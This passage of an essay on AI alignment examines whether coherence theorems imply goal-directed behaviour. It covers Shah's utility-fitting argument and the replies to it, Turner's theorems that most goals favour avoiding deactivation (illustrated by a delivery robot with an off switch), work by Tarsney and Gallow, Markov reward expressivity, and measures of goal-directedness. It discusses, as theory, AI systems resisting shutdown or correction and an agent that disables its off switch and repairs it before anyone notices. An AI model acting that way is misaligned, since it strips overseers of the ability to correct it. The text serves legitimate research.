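Under Shah's rule, the second robot scores 5 points to the policy's 3, so the policy doesn't maximize U. Krueger fixes this by giving no points from the first deviation onward, which reduces the second robot's score to 2 and makes the policy win. The reward based on H already works this way, because a history that has departed from the policy can't re-enter the set.

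The repair works for episodes of any length, even if the length is random. As long as an agent hasn't deviated, following the policy earns a point now and perhaps more later, while deviating earns nothing now or later. Shah accepted the correction. He had been assuming episodes that never end, for which he thought either rule would work.

### A second copy of the policy

For every policy, there is some function U of histories and actions that the policy maximizes. This is trivial because the observer copies U from the policy. Suppose the robot has two possible twitches, observes nothing, and acts for six steps in every episode. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 histories after which it has to act, so the policy is a list of 63 twitches. U contains the same information in a list of 126 numbers, with a 1 for the twitch the policy chooses after each history and a 0 for the other.

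A utility function on a fixed set of outcomes is much more informative, because it summarizes preferences among infinitely many lotteries in a few numbers. Many patterns of preference don't allow such a short summary.

The Allais problem shows the difference. Suppose a network makes the usual choices, A over B and C over D, which no utilities for the three sums of money can fit. An observer can still define a utility function that gives one point for answering "A" when the offer is A or B, and one point for answering "C" when the offer is C or D. The network maximizes that function, but its preferences among lotteries over money still violate the independence axiom. The observer has only changed the outcomes from sums of money to answers to particular questions, and the network's choices don't violate the axiom in that outcome space.

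The claim that any policy maximizes some utility function is therefore true if the observer may include histories and actions in the outcomes. If the utilities must be defined over a coarser outcome space fixed in advance, the claim holds only if the agent may be indifferent to everything.

### What gives the claim content

Some readers concluded from Shah's post that coherence theorems are empty. He later said he had meant only that coherence arguments about whole histories need further assumptions to rule out any behavior. He also conceded that expected utility maximization isn't vacuous when we know a system's *counterfactual behavior*, meaning what it would do in situations that may never arise.

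Counterfactual behavior isn't enough, though, because a policy already specifies behavior for every possible history, and U fits all of that behavior. The concession is correct only if the outcome space is also restricted.

Suppose an agent strictly prefers one member of every pair drawn from ten fixed outcomes. There are 45 pairs. If the agent tossed a coin to settle each one, the chance that all 45 preferences would fit some ranking is 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in 9.7 million. But suppose an observer sees only the nine choices that pit the first outcome against the second, the second against the third, and so on up to the tenth. These can't form a cycle, so they fit some ranking whatever the agent chose. All 45 choices would also fit a ranking if the observer could count an outcome as different each time it is offered.

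Shah doubted that restricting utilities to world states would be enough, unless the states were very coarse and included only features that people care about. He was more optimistic about particular systems. When a reviewer of his post brought up *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims in search of food, Shah agreed that it will often be obvious which resources are scarce for a given system. That is reasonable for a bacterium, because biologists know what it lives on. It is harder to say what is scarce for a language model, which might use up computing time or the user's patience without either affecting its choices.

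### The shorter explanation

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses an important connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximizer.

He imagines sending someone a Python program that predicts the twitching robot. A very short program could print "twitch" repeatedly. A longer one could model the whole world, work out the consequences of each possible movement, and pick the one that scores highest on a utility function that rewards whatever the robot actually does, but it would predict no better. By contrast, someone predicting a chess program's next move would usually do better to ask what she would play if she wanted to win than to calculate the move by hand from the source code.

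If Fernandez is right, an observer has a way to choose an outcome space, which the axioms don't provide. She can use the outcomes that give the shortest accurate prediction. For the delivery robot with two doors, "front door after the northern road, back door after the southern one" is shorter than any story about what the robot values. If the robot also found its way around roadblocks and went back to charge when its battery ran low, an explanation in terms of parcels and charge might become the shorter one. (Researchers have since developed formal measures of goal-directedness.)

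Shah replied that the proposal proves too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but that gives them no reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world. He also considered the proposal compatible with his own post, because it starts from goal-directedness and not from utility maximization alone.

The laptop example is a good objection to the part of the proposal that depends on what the observer knows. It is a weak objection to the part about program length, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop is the same whether or not its owner understands computers. But Fernandez notes that switching to another programming language can change program lengths by up to a fixed amount. That may be enough to reverse the verdict when the two explanations are close in length. One commenter added that to find out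 whether a proposed AI system is best modeled as a maximizer, someone has to work out how it would behave, and by then she could probably answer directly whether it would deceive people.

### Too large to build

Krueger agreed with Shah's conclusion and thought it highly valuable, but he thought much of what Shah criticized might still hold once a policy's size is taken into account. A policy that assigns an arbitrary action to every history is a lookup table, and he suspected it would be larger than the physical universe.

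If a robot has two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, the number of possible histories quadruples with every step. After 133 steps, which take less than 14 seconds for a robot that twitches ten times a second, there are more than 10⁸⁰ histories, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real network must therefore treat many histories alike. Krueger compared this to grouping histories into classes, which he saw as a step toward caring about states of the world.

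Shah replied that the randomly twitching robot needs no table, since it picks each twitch at random when the time comes. The agent that always chooses "A" is a better counterexample, because its policy is deterministic and fits into one sentence. Limits on size exclude nearly all policies, and nearly all aimless ones, but some aimless policies are very small. A network also has to group histories somehow, but its size doesn't determine which ones it groups. The delivery robot could save memory by ignoring either the road it came by or its battery.

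Krueger also mentioned an analogy, which he credited to Yudkowsky, of an agent that understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be harder to build than one without the exception, and perhaps incoherent agents are harder to build in the same way. Shah thought an AI system's beliefs would probably be logically coherent wherever people's are, but he considered this quite different from showing that the system has a goal.

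### Agents that already care about something

In a review of Shah's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behavior, but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said they did. She read him as claiming that a goal-directed agent must be an expected utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. She thought they deserved study because they are both the main source of danger from AI and the most direct protection against it. She added that the usual theorems make poor assumptions for this purpose, and that researchers should look for better ones.

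Shah largely accepted this description of what the theorems do. He thought they describe how a goal-directed agent should think. He was correcting an impression that readers had taken from essays and talks, whether or not anyone had intended it. He also thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, and he became more confident of this as reinforcement learning began to look like a more promising route to powerful AI.

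Kosoy's reading makes the argument easier to defend by turning its fifth step into a premise. That premise supplies the outcome space, because anyone who assumes that an agent has goals must already have some idea what those goals are about.

Grace starts from a similar place, but she is more interested in what happens to agents whose goals are muddled. She calls the twitching creature Alex and supposes that real preferences and beliefs produce its twitches. If those preferences conflict, Alex has a reason to change, even though some utility function fits everything it has done so far. She adds that coherence doesn't need to exclude any behavior in order to matter, since it may still make some behavior more likely. (Rob Bensinger, commenting on Grace, suggested that Shah replace "imply" in his title with "entail", because "imply" often suggests mere probability. The post now has that title.)

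Her more realistic example is an assistant bot that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, and then accepts $1 off in return for limiting the user to evenings. The user ends up paying $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. The bot might simply enjoy talking to the gym's sales bot, in which case it has lost nothing. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting something it cares about and has a reason to stop.

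Shah replied that he had never disputed this. He thinks the argument works if an agent cares about things and those things are probably simple. But he objected to inferring from an agent's intelligence that it cares about anything. He questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, cared about things, and he thought that even a superintelligent expert system might not. Grace distinguished between *weakly* having goals, or having some drive toward something at least some of the time, and *strongly* having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence gives an agent of the first kind a reason to become more like the second, and that nobody knew how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that people still violate the axioms in the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

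The pressure toward coherence also depends on the outcome space. Grace considers a creature that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days. If "red ball on Tuesday" is an outcome in its own right, the creature is coherent and has no reason of its own to change. But suppose its owner refuses to buy a red ball for $13, and the creature then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. They could have had the ball for $2 less, so she has a reason to retrain the creature. That reason depends on her own outcome space, which doesn't distinguish between days of the week. Retraining by an owner seems a more promising source of pressure than self-correction, because it also applies to networks with no preferences of their own, but it leads to coherence about what the owner values.

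### Health points

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that Grace had left the main problem unsolved because she hadn't explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. Grace wants to look for preferences inside the agent, but she suggests that a preference there is something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this again defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's objection applies again.

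Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they run out. People could prove theorems about health points, and the concept clearly has something to do with health, but nobody knows how many health points a real person has or what exactly the number would measure. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem doctors could use to assign such points when deciding whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but he expected trouble if engineers tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible. He thought people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make a similar mistake.

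In 2019, Ngo had already tried to define coherence for behavior observed over time. The classical theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single moment, between lotteries with known probabilities. But an observer of a real system sees a limited number of actions and must guess the beliefs behind them. If the system may be indifferent between outcomes, complete indifference is consistent with anything it does, and if it may have any beliefs, any finite series of actions is consistent with some strange set of them.

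Like the pizza customer, a real agent never returns to exactly the same state. Ngo's traveler pays $150 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, on to Berkeley and back, but she comes home slightly older, remembers the trip and may be sunburned. People usually ignore such differences, but no theorem requires a network to ignore them. Ngo concluded that the coherence claim could be saved only by sorting outcomes by features people consider important and by adding limits on beliefs and indifference. The mathematics wouldn't justify any of those choices. He preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

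Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal on decision theory, replied that two complete histories of the world should count as the same outcome if no optimization process, such as evolution or the training of a network, is likely to distinguish between them. Nobody is likely to care whether the robot twitches left, right, right or right, left, right. These histories are then one outcome, so no utility function over outcomes can rank the sequence that occurred above the other.

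The robot still counts as a maximizer if it is indifferent to everything. But suppose that twitching drains its battery, and that battery charge is one of the things training would select for. The robot is then wasting energy according to any utility function that values charge but not twitching, so Dai's restriction does give some meaning to calling it incoherent. Ngo answered that a coherence argument adds little for anyone who relies on facts about which goals to expect. That is a bit too dismissive, because the argument could still show that a system with roughly those goals has reason to pursue them more consistently. But Dai's restriction includes everything that any optimization process might care about, and a particular network may care about only a small part of that, or about nothing at all.

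## An agent with an off switch: utilities over states and over histories

Shah's construction fits some utility function to any policy, but it doesn't show what agents with most utility functions would do. If nearly every goal gave an agent a reason to stay switched on, people could predict that an AI system would have such a reason even if they didn't know its goal. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved several theorems of this kind and thought they suggested that a very intelligent agent would probably resist correction. Whether such a prediction follows depends on whether utilities are assigned to states or to histories, as an example with three moves shows.

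### Three moves and a switch

Suppose the delivery robot is back at the depot and has three moves left. On the first move, it either presses its own off switch or leaves it alone. On each of the next two, its network sends one of two commands, "garage" or "mail room". If the robot is on, it drives to that room, or stays there if it has already arrived. If it is off, its wheels and camera have no power, and the network keeps sending commands that have no effect.

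| Off switch | Two commands | What the camera records | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | Garage, garage | Nothing | Off |
| Pressed | Garage, mail room | Nothing | Off |
| Pressed | Mail room, garage | Nothing | Off |
| Pressed | Mail room, mail room | Nothing | Off |
| Left alone | Garage, garage | Garage, garage | In the garage |
| Left alone | Garage, mail room | Garage, mail room | In the mail room |
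| Left alone | Mail room, garage | Mail room, garage | In the garage |
| Left alone | Mail room, mail room | Mail room, mail room | In the mail room |

There are eight histories if the robot's actions count, five if only the camera's record counts, and three final states.

Now give every outcome a utility at random, drawing each number independently from the range between 0 and 1. Ties have a probability of zero, and each outcome is as likely as any other to come out on top. The robot can bring about whichever outcome it likes best, so it should leave the switch alone exactly when the top outcome lies on that side:

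| Outcome space | Outcomes with the robot on | Outcomes with the robot off | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories that include actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Observation histories | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Final states | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

The gap grows with the number of moves. If the robot had ten moves after the first instead of two, staying on would be best for 1,024 of 1,025 observation histories. It would still be best for two of the three final states and half of the histories that include actions.

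### What each count assumes

All three figures assume that the world is deterministic, that the robot knows how the world works, and that the robot always picks the best option. Each figure also has an assumption of its own.

The figure of 1/2 depends on counting commands that have no effect. If the switch also stopped the network, there would be only one history on the "off" side, and staying on would be best 4/5 of the time even with actions included. So the even split comes from the model's convention that an agent acts at every step, whatever has happened to it.

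The answer for observation histories depends on the robot being unable to observe its own commands. If the network received a log of those commands as an input, and kept receiving it after the camera failed, there would be eight observation histories, four on each side, and the answer would fall from 4/5 to 1/2.

If utilities are defined over final states, the answer depends on how many rooms there are and whether the observer tells them apart. Nine rooms would give 9/10. An observer who counted the garage and the mail room as a single state, "still running", would get 1/2.

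A finer space can weaken the prediction even though it excludes no utility functions. Any utility function over final states is also a function over histories with actions. It assigns one number to all four "off" histories, a second to the two that end in the garage, and a third to the two that end in the mail room. The functions that people would normally think of as goals are therefore still in the larger set, but a random draw over the eight histories has no chance of selecting them because it has no chance of producing those ties.

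### Turner's theorems

In his dissertation, Turner works with *Markov decision processes*, environments where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward at each step. He proves that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation.

His proofs don't need a random draw. Any five different numbers, such as 1 to 5, can be assigned to the five observation histories in 120 ways, and the highest number goes to "off" in 24 of them. Staying on is therefore best in the other 96, or 4/5 of the cases, whichever numbers are used.

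The agent also doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer. Turner extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures whose target can be changed by adjusting a few settings, and shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

Power here means, roughly, how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of n independent draws averages n/(n + 1). With utilities over final states, the robot can expect 2/3 if it stays on and 1/2 if it doesn't. Over observation histories, the figures are 4/5 and 1/2. Over histories that include actions, it can expect 4/5 either way, so a robot that can't move or see has as much power as one that can. This is a good reason to think such histories are the wrong outcomes for measuring power.

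Turner drew a similar contrast in blog posts from the same period. The tendency to stay alive is strong for utilities over observation histories, moderate for rewards on states, and absent for utilities over histories that include actions. It is absent in the last case because exchanging the values of the "on" and "off" histories turns any utility function for which staying on is best into one for which pressing the switch is best, so the two kinds come in pairs. An agent with a typical utility function over such histories would appear to twitch at random, as Shah's robot did.

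Favoring simple utility functions doesn't automatically bring the tendency back. For example, a utility function could award a point for each action that matches a fixed list of three. Each such function can be written in one line, and four of the eight possible lists begin with pressing the switch.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whatever holds for most utility functions also holds for most coherent preferences. Turner concluded that learning that an agent is coherent over states or observations is some evidence that it will try to stay on, but learning that it is coherent over histories with actions is not.

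This improves on calling coherence simply trivial or nontrivial, because it attaches a number to each outcome space. But the number depends on the assumption that every reshuffling of the utilities is equally likely, and training doesn't choose a network's goals at random. The theorems are about whatever the trained network maximizes, if it maximizes anything, and Turner later warned against assuming that this is the reward function. In his view, reward mostly determines how training changes the network.

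Whether an AI system has reason to seek power also depends on its environment. Turner imagines a universe whose two halves can't affect each other, with people in one half and an AI system in the other. If the system's utility is the sum of one term for each half, nothing it does can change the term for the people's half. So it has no reason to seek power over them, even if its goals are terrible.

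Including actions can also help a designer. Suppose people control the off switch, and the robot can disable it in the morning and repair it before closing time. A utility function over final states can't penalize this, because the final state is the same either way. One proposal in the discussion of Turner's work was a function that assigns zero to any history in which the agent disables the switch, and a positive value that depends on the last state to every other history. An agent that maximizes this function will leave the switch alone if it can.

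### Is the domain an extra assumption?

Turner and Shah disagreed about how to describe this. Shah had said that coherence arguments need a further assumption to predict anything, for instance that there is a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Turner replied that coherence is sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over. Shah answered that this is itself an assumption, and not an obviously true one. Turner didn't see what was additional about it, since anyone who makes a coherence argument has already specified a domain.

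Shah suspected that the disagreement was only about the meaning of "assumption". Suppose someone argues that a superintelligent AI will satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and will therefore pursue goals such as staying alive. Shah thought both sides would call this argument invalid, or at least incomplete. He split it into two steps. The first goes from an unknown premise, which he marked with a question mark, to coherence over states of the world. The second goes from that coherence to the goals. Shah wanted arguments that conclude there is a real chance of building a catastrophic agent, so he couldn't begin with an agent whose domain was given.

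Turner is right about theorems, which can't be stated without a domain. For predictions about a trained network, Shah's formulation is more helpful, because the question mark stands for a fact about the network that someone has to establish. His second step is also incomplete. Even over final states, pressing the switch is optimal under one utility function in three, so coherence leads to staying on only with a further premise about which goals are likely.

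### Goals drawn at random over final outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney has since studied that premise in a more general setting. He drops Turner's assumption that utility is a discounted sum of rewards and allows any utility function over the final outcomes of a decision tree. To model ignorance of an agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random from a probability distribution. The distribution must be *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable an assignment of utilities is, and *regular*, meaning that it doesn't rule out any region of possible utilities.

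Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that no such all-purpose goal can rank every pair of options. For example, suppose an agent has to choose between outcome A for certain and a coin toss between B and C. If the three utilities are 0, 0.1 and 1 in some order, the toss is better unless A has utility 1, so it is better in two thirds of the arrangements. If the utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1, the toss is better only when A has utility 0, which is one third of the arrangements. We therefore can't say which option most goals favor without knowing something about the agent's goals.

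The prediction becomes more reliable as an agent gets closer to absolute power. Suppose the delivery robot can press its switch on any of the three moves, instead of only on the first. If it leaves the switch alone at first, it can still reach all three final states. Waiting is then at least as good as pressing for every utility function over final states, whatever the draw.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires, but he is more skeptical. He tests Nick Bostrom's claim that certain means are useful for almost any end. He finds that instrumentally rational agents tend to make choices that leave less to chance, to preserve their desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The third tendency applies to the off switch, at least if we don't count a switched-off robot's commands as choices.

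To see how the first bias can arise, suppose an agent has three options: one certain outcome and two coin tosses, each between two further outcomes. Suppose also that all five utilities are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The certain outcome is best about 37% of the time, and each toss about 32%. A toss's expected utility is the average of two draws, so it tends to be closer to the middle and is less likely to be the best or the worst.

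Gallow finds no bias toward the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources and improving one's own thinking. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of an existential catastrophe weakly at best. Tarsney treats this as a gap in the existing arguments that agents will seek power, not as proof that they won't. Both find that random goals favor keeping options open, and both doubt that this alone predicts much about what an agent will do.

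### Two lamps and one reward

An observer who leaves actions out of the outcomes can also leave out too much. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who wants to convey a task to a learning agent through rewards. A *Markov reward function* assigns a number to each combination of state and action, and sometimes next state, but ignores everything that happened earlier. Most reinforcement learning uses such rewards.

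One of their examples, with the labels changed, goes as follows. A red lamp lights up, and the agent presses button 1 or button 2. Then a green lamp lights up, and it presses one of the buttons again. The task is to press the same button both times. Write r(red, 1) for the reward for pressing button 1 at the red lamp, and V(1, 2) for the total reward for pressing button 1 and then button 2. Then

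V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) = r(red, 1) + r(green, 1) + r(red, 2) + r(green, 2)

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = r(red, 1) + r(green, 2) + r(red, 2) + r(green, 1)

The right-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so the two sums are equal. If both matching policies were better than both mixed ones, the first sum would be larger. So no reward function on single lamp-button pairs can express the task. Discounting the second reward doesn't help, since it multiplies both green terms in each line by the same amount.

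If both matching policies are optimal, all four policies must be equally good. Suppose a network presses button 1 twice on some days and button 2 twice on others, but never presses both on the same day. An observer who defines outcomes as lamp-button pairs can fit a reward function to this behavior only by assuming that the network is indifferent between the buttons, and the fact that it never mixes them would then look like chance.

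Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whatever that direction is, when the state is only the agent's position. Another requires the agent to choose correctly in a state it never reaches, though the problem there seems to be with the task itself.

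They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The share rose when they let acceptable policies differ a little in value, as long as each was better than every unacceptable one. The lamp task is still impossible to express under this looser condition, because the proof doesn't depend on the two matching policies being equally good.

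The matching agent is coherent over whole histories, since a utility of 1 for matching and 0 for mixing fits it perfectly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies what separates this description from one over states. If preferences over histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some reward function always fits them, provided the reward for a step may depend on everything before it. That reward can be the amount by which the step raises the utility of the history so far.

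For Markov rewards, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom as well. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them, or remove it, but must never reverse it. The lamp task breaks this rule. Pressing button 1 at the red lamp makes "green, 1" better than "green, 2", and pressing button 2 there makes it worse. Whichever of the two the agent prefers when nothing comes before it, one of the first presses reverses that preference. (If it is indifferent between them, each first press creates a preference, which the axiom also forbids.)

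Avoiding sure losses doesn't require the fifth axiom, which says that the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks what is still to come. This axiom is close to Gustafsson's view that the route to an option shouldn't matter. An observer who assumes a sum of rewards on states therefore assumes a good deal more than coherence.

This case is easy to repair by splitting the green-lamp state in two, "green, after button 1" and "green, after button 2", and awarding a point for matching. Bowling and colleagues mention the same fix for an agent that dislikes risk. Suppose such an agent first receives 0 points or 1, with equal probability, and then chooses whether to take 1 more. It scores a plan by the average total minus three times the variance. Always taking the extra point gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Taking it only after a 0 gives exactly 1 point every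 time, for a score of 1. Under the better plan, the second choice depends on the first result, so the state has to record that result. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which Markovian rewards can express risk-sensitive and multi-objective tasks.

In both examples, adding one fact about the past to the state is enough. The observer knows which fact to add because she already knows the task. If she didn't, she might be tempted to add the whole past.

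### When only the ending counts

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, consider an agent in a deterministic world that sees the complete state at every step and can base its choice on the state and the time. Only the state at some final time has value of its own. They prove that some policies are optimal only in the trivial case where all final states have the same value, which makes every policy optimal.

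A delivery robot can drive between a garage and a mail room, but it always stays in the room where it starts. Staying in the garage is optimal only if the garage is at least as good as the mail room, and staying in the mail room is optimal only if the reverse is true. If the two rooms are the only final states, always staying put is therefore optimal only for a robot that doesn't care where it ends up.

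The general proof works backward from the final states. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from each of two states, and its policy picks A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the final states it reaches from A and B must have the same value. When equations like this link all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have the same value. Otherwise, the policy is also optimal for some set of values that aren't all equal.

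This proof doesn't use trades or a money pump, and it doesn't need a list of resources. It also extends to nearly optimal agents, for which an inconsistent choice shows that two values are close instead of equal. But because the theorem assumes less, it may not be enough to show an inconsistency that would follow from a stronger assumption. For example, the robot with two doors makes two choices that involve four different final states, so no pair of states comes up twice. The theorem doesn't show that these choices are inconsistent unless the observer leaves the battery out of the final state or assumes, as before, that more charge is better.

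Wentworth and Lorell call the absence of earlier rewards "load-bearing", because the all-policies construction would fit any behavior if there were rewards at every step. They compare this to physics, where one can produce any electric field by arranging charges, but the field in the empty space between the charges has to obey strict rules. In their view, coherence restricts what an agent does far away, in time or space, from the things it cares about. So a critic can call utility maximization trivial while a defender finds it informative, because they have different outcomes in mind.

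The theorem also needs different routes to lead to the same state. Commenting on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Steve Byrnes pointed out that the theorem is trivial when the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes ever meet, because each final state then has only one route to it, and that route is the best. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. An observer who puts the whole past into the state creates this situation. If the robot's final state includes a log of its moves, "in the garage, having come straight here" and "in the garage, by way of the mail room" are different final states, and staying put is again optimal for a robot with preferences over final states.

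The real world arguably always contains such a log. The laws of physics don't destroy information, so a wish never to use one's little finger is, strictly speaking, a wish about the positions of air molecules decades from now. Byrnes considers this an irrelevant technicality, because many different histories end in states that no one can tell apart by measurement. An agent that cares about what a ledger will record in 2050 can do as it likes for years and then hack into the ledger. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, he would describe the agent as caring about its history.

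This is a sensible way to speak, but the verdict then depends on what someone can measure or alter, and the theorem doesn't specify whose abilities count. Wentworth's answer was that real agents can't see the microscopic state, so a proper treatment has to include uncertainty. But once an agent is unsure which state it is in, the argument can no longer assign a value to each earlier state, and the proof fails. The agent may also start using the world as a memory, as the robot would if it left the garage door open to remind itself that it had already been inside. An observer who saw it treat open and closed doors differently would have to decide whether it cared about the doors or was using them as a reminder.

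Another commenter asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to have goals about final states. Wentworth replied that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximized a utility function over distant things. He also still accepted his earlier reason, that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently because people care about those resources and can easily measure them. The commenter answered that any system counts as an optimizer under some encoding of the world, however unnatural, so the danger depends on how closely that encoding resembles ours. Wentworth is right that his theorem needs only a notion of time and distance as a starting point, but to apply it to a particular network, an observer must also choose a final moment and decide which differences between final states count.

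## A mouse in a grid: measuring goal-directedness against chosen outcomes

Every policy fits some utility function, but some utility functions predict a system's behavior much better than a blind guess would. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) turns this difference into a score. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

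### Scoring the mouse

A mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which. It moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8.

To measure how goal-directed the mouse is, an observer first chooses the mouse's move as the decision variable and whether it gets the cheese as the outcome variable. She then picks a utility function over that outcome, say 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

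Next she works out what behavior this utility function predicts, without assuming that the mouse is good at getting cheese. For each average utility that the mouse could attain, she takes the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the *maximum-entropy* policy, since entropy is a measure of randomness. For a single decision, such policies have the form

probability of a move = exp(β · utility of that move) / (sum of the same term over all moves)

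The number β measures competence. If β is zero, the mouse is equally likely to move in either direction, and as β grows, it moves toward the cheese more reliably. The value β = ln 2 best predicts this mouse's behavior, giving a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8 for moving toward the cheese.

Finally, she takes the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves, and subtracts the same figure for a uniform guess:

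(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) − ln ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

This is the mouse's *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because β can be negative. A mouse that picks either move with equal probability scores 0. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. An observer with no particular utility function in mind can choose a family of them and take the mouse's highest score across the family.

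### Five mice and three outcome spaces

The score depends heavily on the variables. Suppose the observer allows every utility function over the outcome she has chosen, and compares five mice:

| What the mouse does | Outcome: cheese or no cheese | Outcome: which side it ends on | Outcome: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes toward the cheese four times in five | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
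| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether an observer finds signs of a goal depends on which outcomes they record. A mouse that always goes left will show no sign of a goal if the observer records only whether it gets the cheese. The same is true of a mouse that always gets the cheese if the observer records only which side it ends up on.

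In the last column the outcome includes everything the mouse smelled and did, so it is a history with actions. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The mouse that goes for the cheese four times in five scores less only because it is partly random. The same holds for any number of steps. If the family contains all functions of the history, it contains the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to its actions, and the maximum-entropy prediction for that function is the policy itself. The score then measures how far the policy is from random, whether or not it pursues a goal. Shah's construction therefore applies once the family is wide enough.

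MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid the trivial result by leaving the system's own actions out of the outcome. They say that scoring a language model against its own output text would not be very insightful. They also warn of the opposite mistake, where a system gets a misleadingly low score because it pursues something nobody thought to measure.

One of the paper's theorems shows that if an agent can affect a distant variable only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high on the nearer one. An agent that is goal-directed toward next week's state of the world is therefore at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's. This helps an observer detect goals without looking far ahead. But it makes the score harder to use for finding the right outcome, since a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake. Describing the same outcome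 more finely can't lower the score either, because any function of the coarse outcome is also a function of the fine one. An observer who looked only for the highest score would therefore tend to choose ever more detailed descriptions.

Their experiments show how a designer's description of the goal can mislead. They used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge, a goal in the top right corner and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the goal-directedness of an optimal policy each time. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when measured against the official reward, but rose slightly, from 34.3 to 35.4, when measured against a flexible family of functions over states. The optimal policy still headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility function than the official one predicted it just as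 well as before. An observer who knew only the official reward might have thought that the agent had become half as goal-directed.

### The reward that is zero everywhere

Shah's function distinguishes every history. The opposite extreme is a reward function that is zero everywhere, which distinguishes nothing. This function came up in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Such a function must make the policy's action in each state at least as good as every alternative. With zero reward, each comparison becomes 0 ≥ 0, so every policy is optimal.

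Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, remark that modeling something as an agent with a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but also no substantial ones. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behavior changes in at least some cases when the workings of its surroundings change. This excludes a system that behaves the same way however its surroundings work. It doesn't exclude a constant utility function, because any change in behavior is also optimal for an agent that is indifferent to all outcomes.

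MEG handles the constant function more directly, by giving it a score of zero. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy attains the same average utility, and the most random policy chooses its actions uniformly. Its predictions are therefore no better than a uniform guess. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise points out that constant rewards can no longer explain every behavior once the agent is assumed to follow a maximum-entropy rule.

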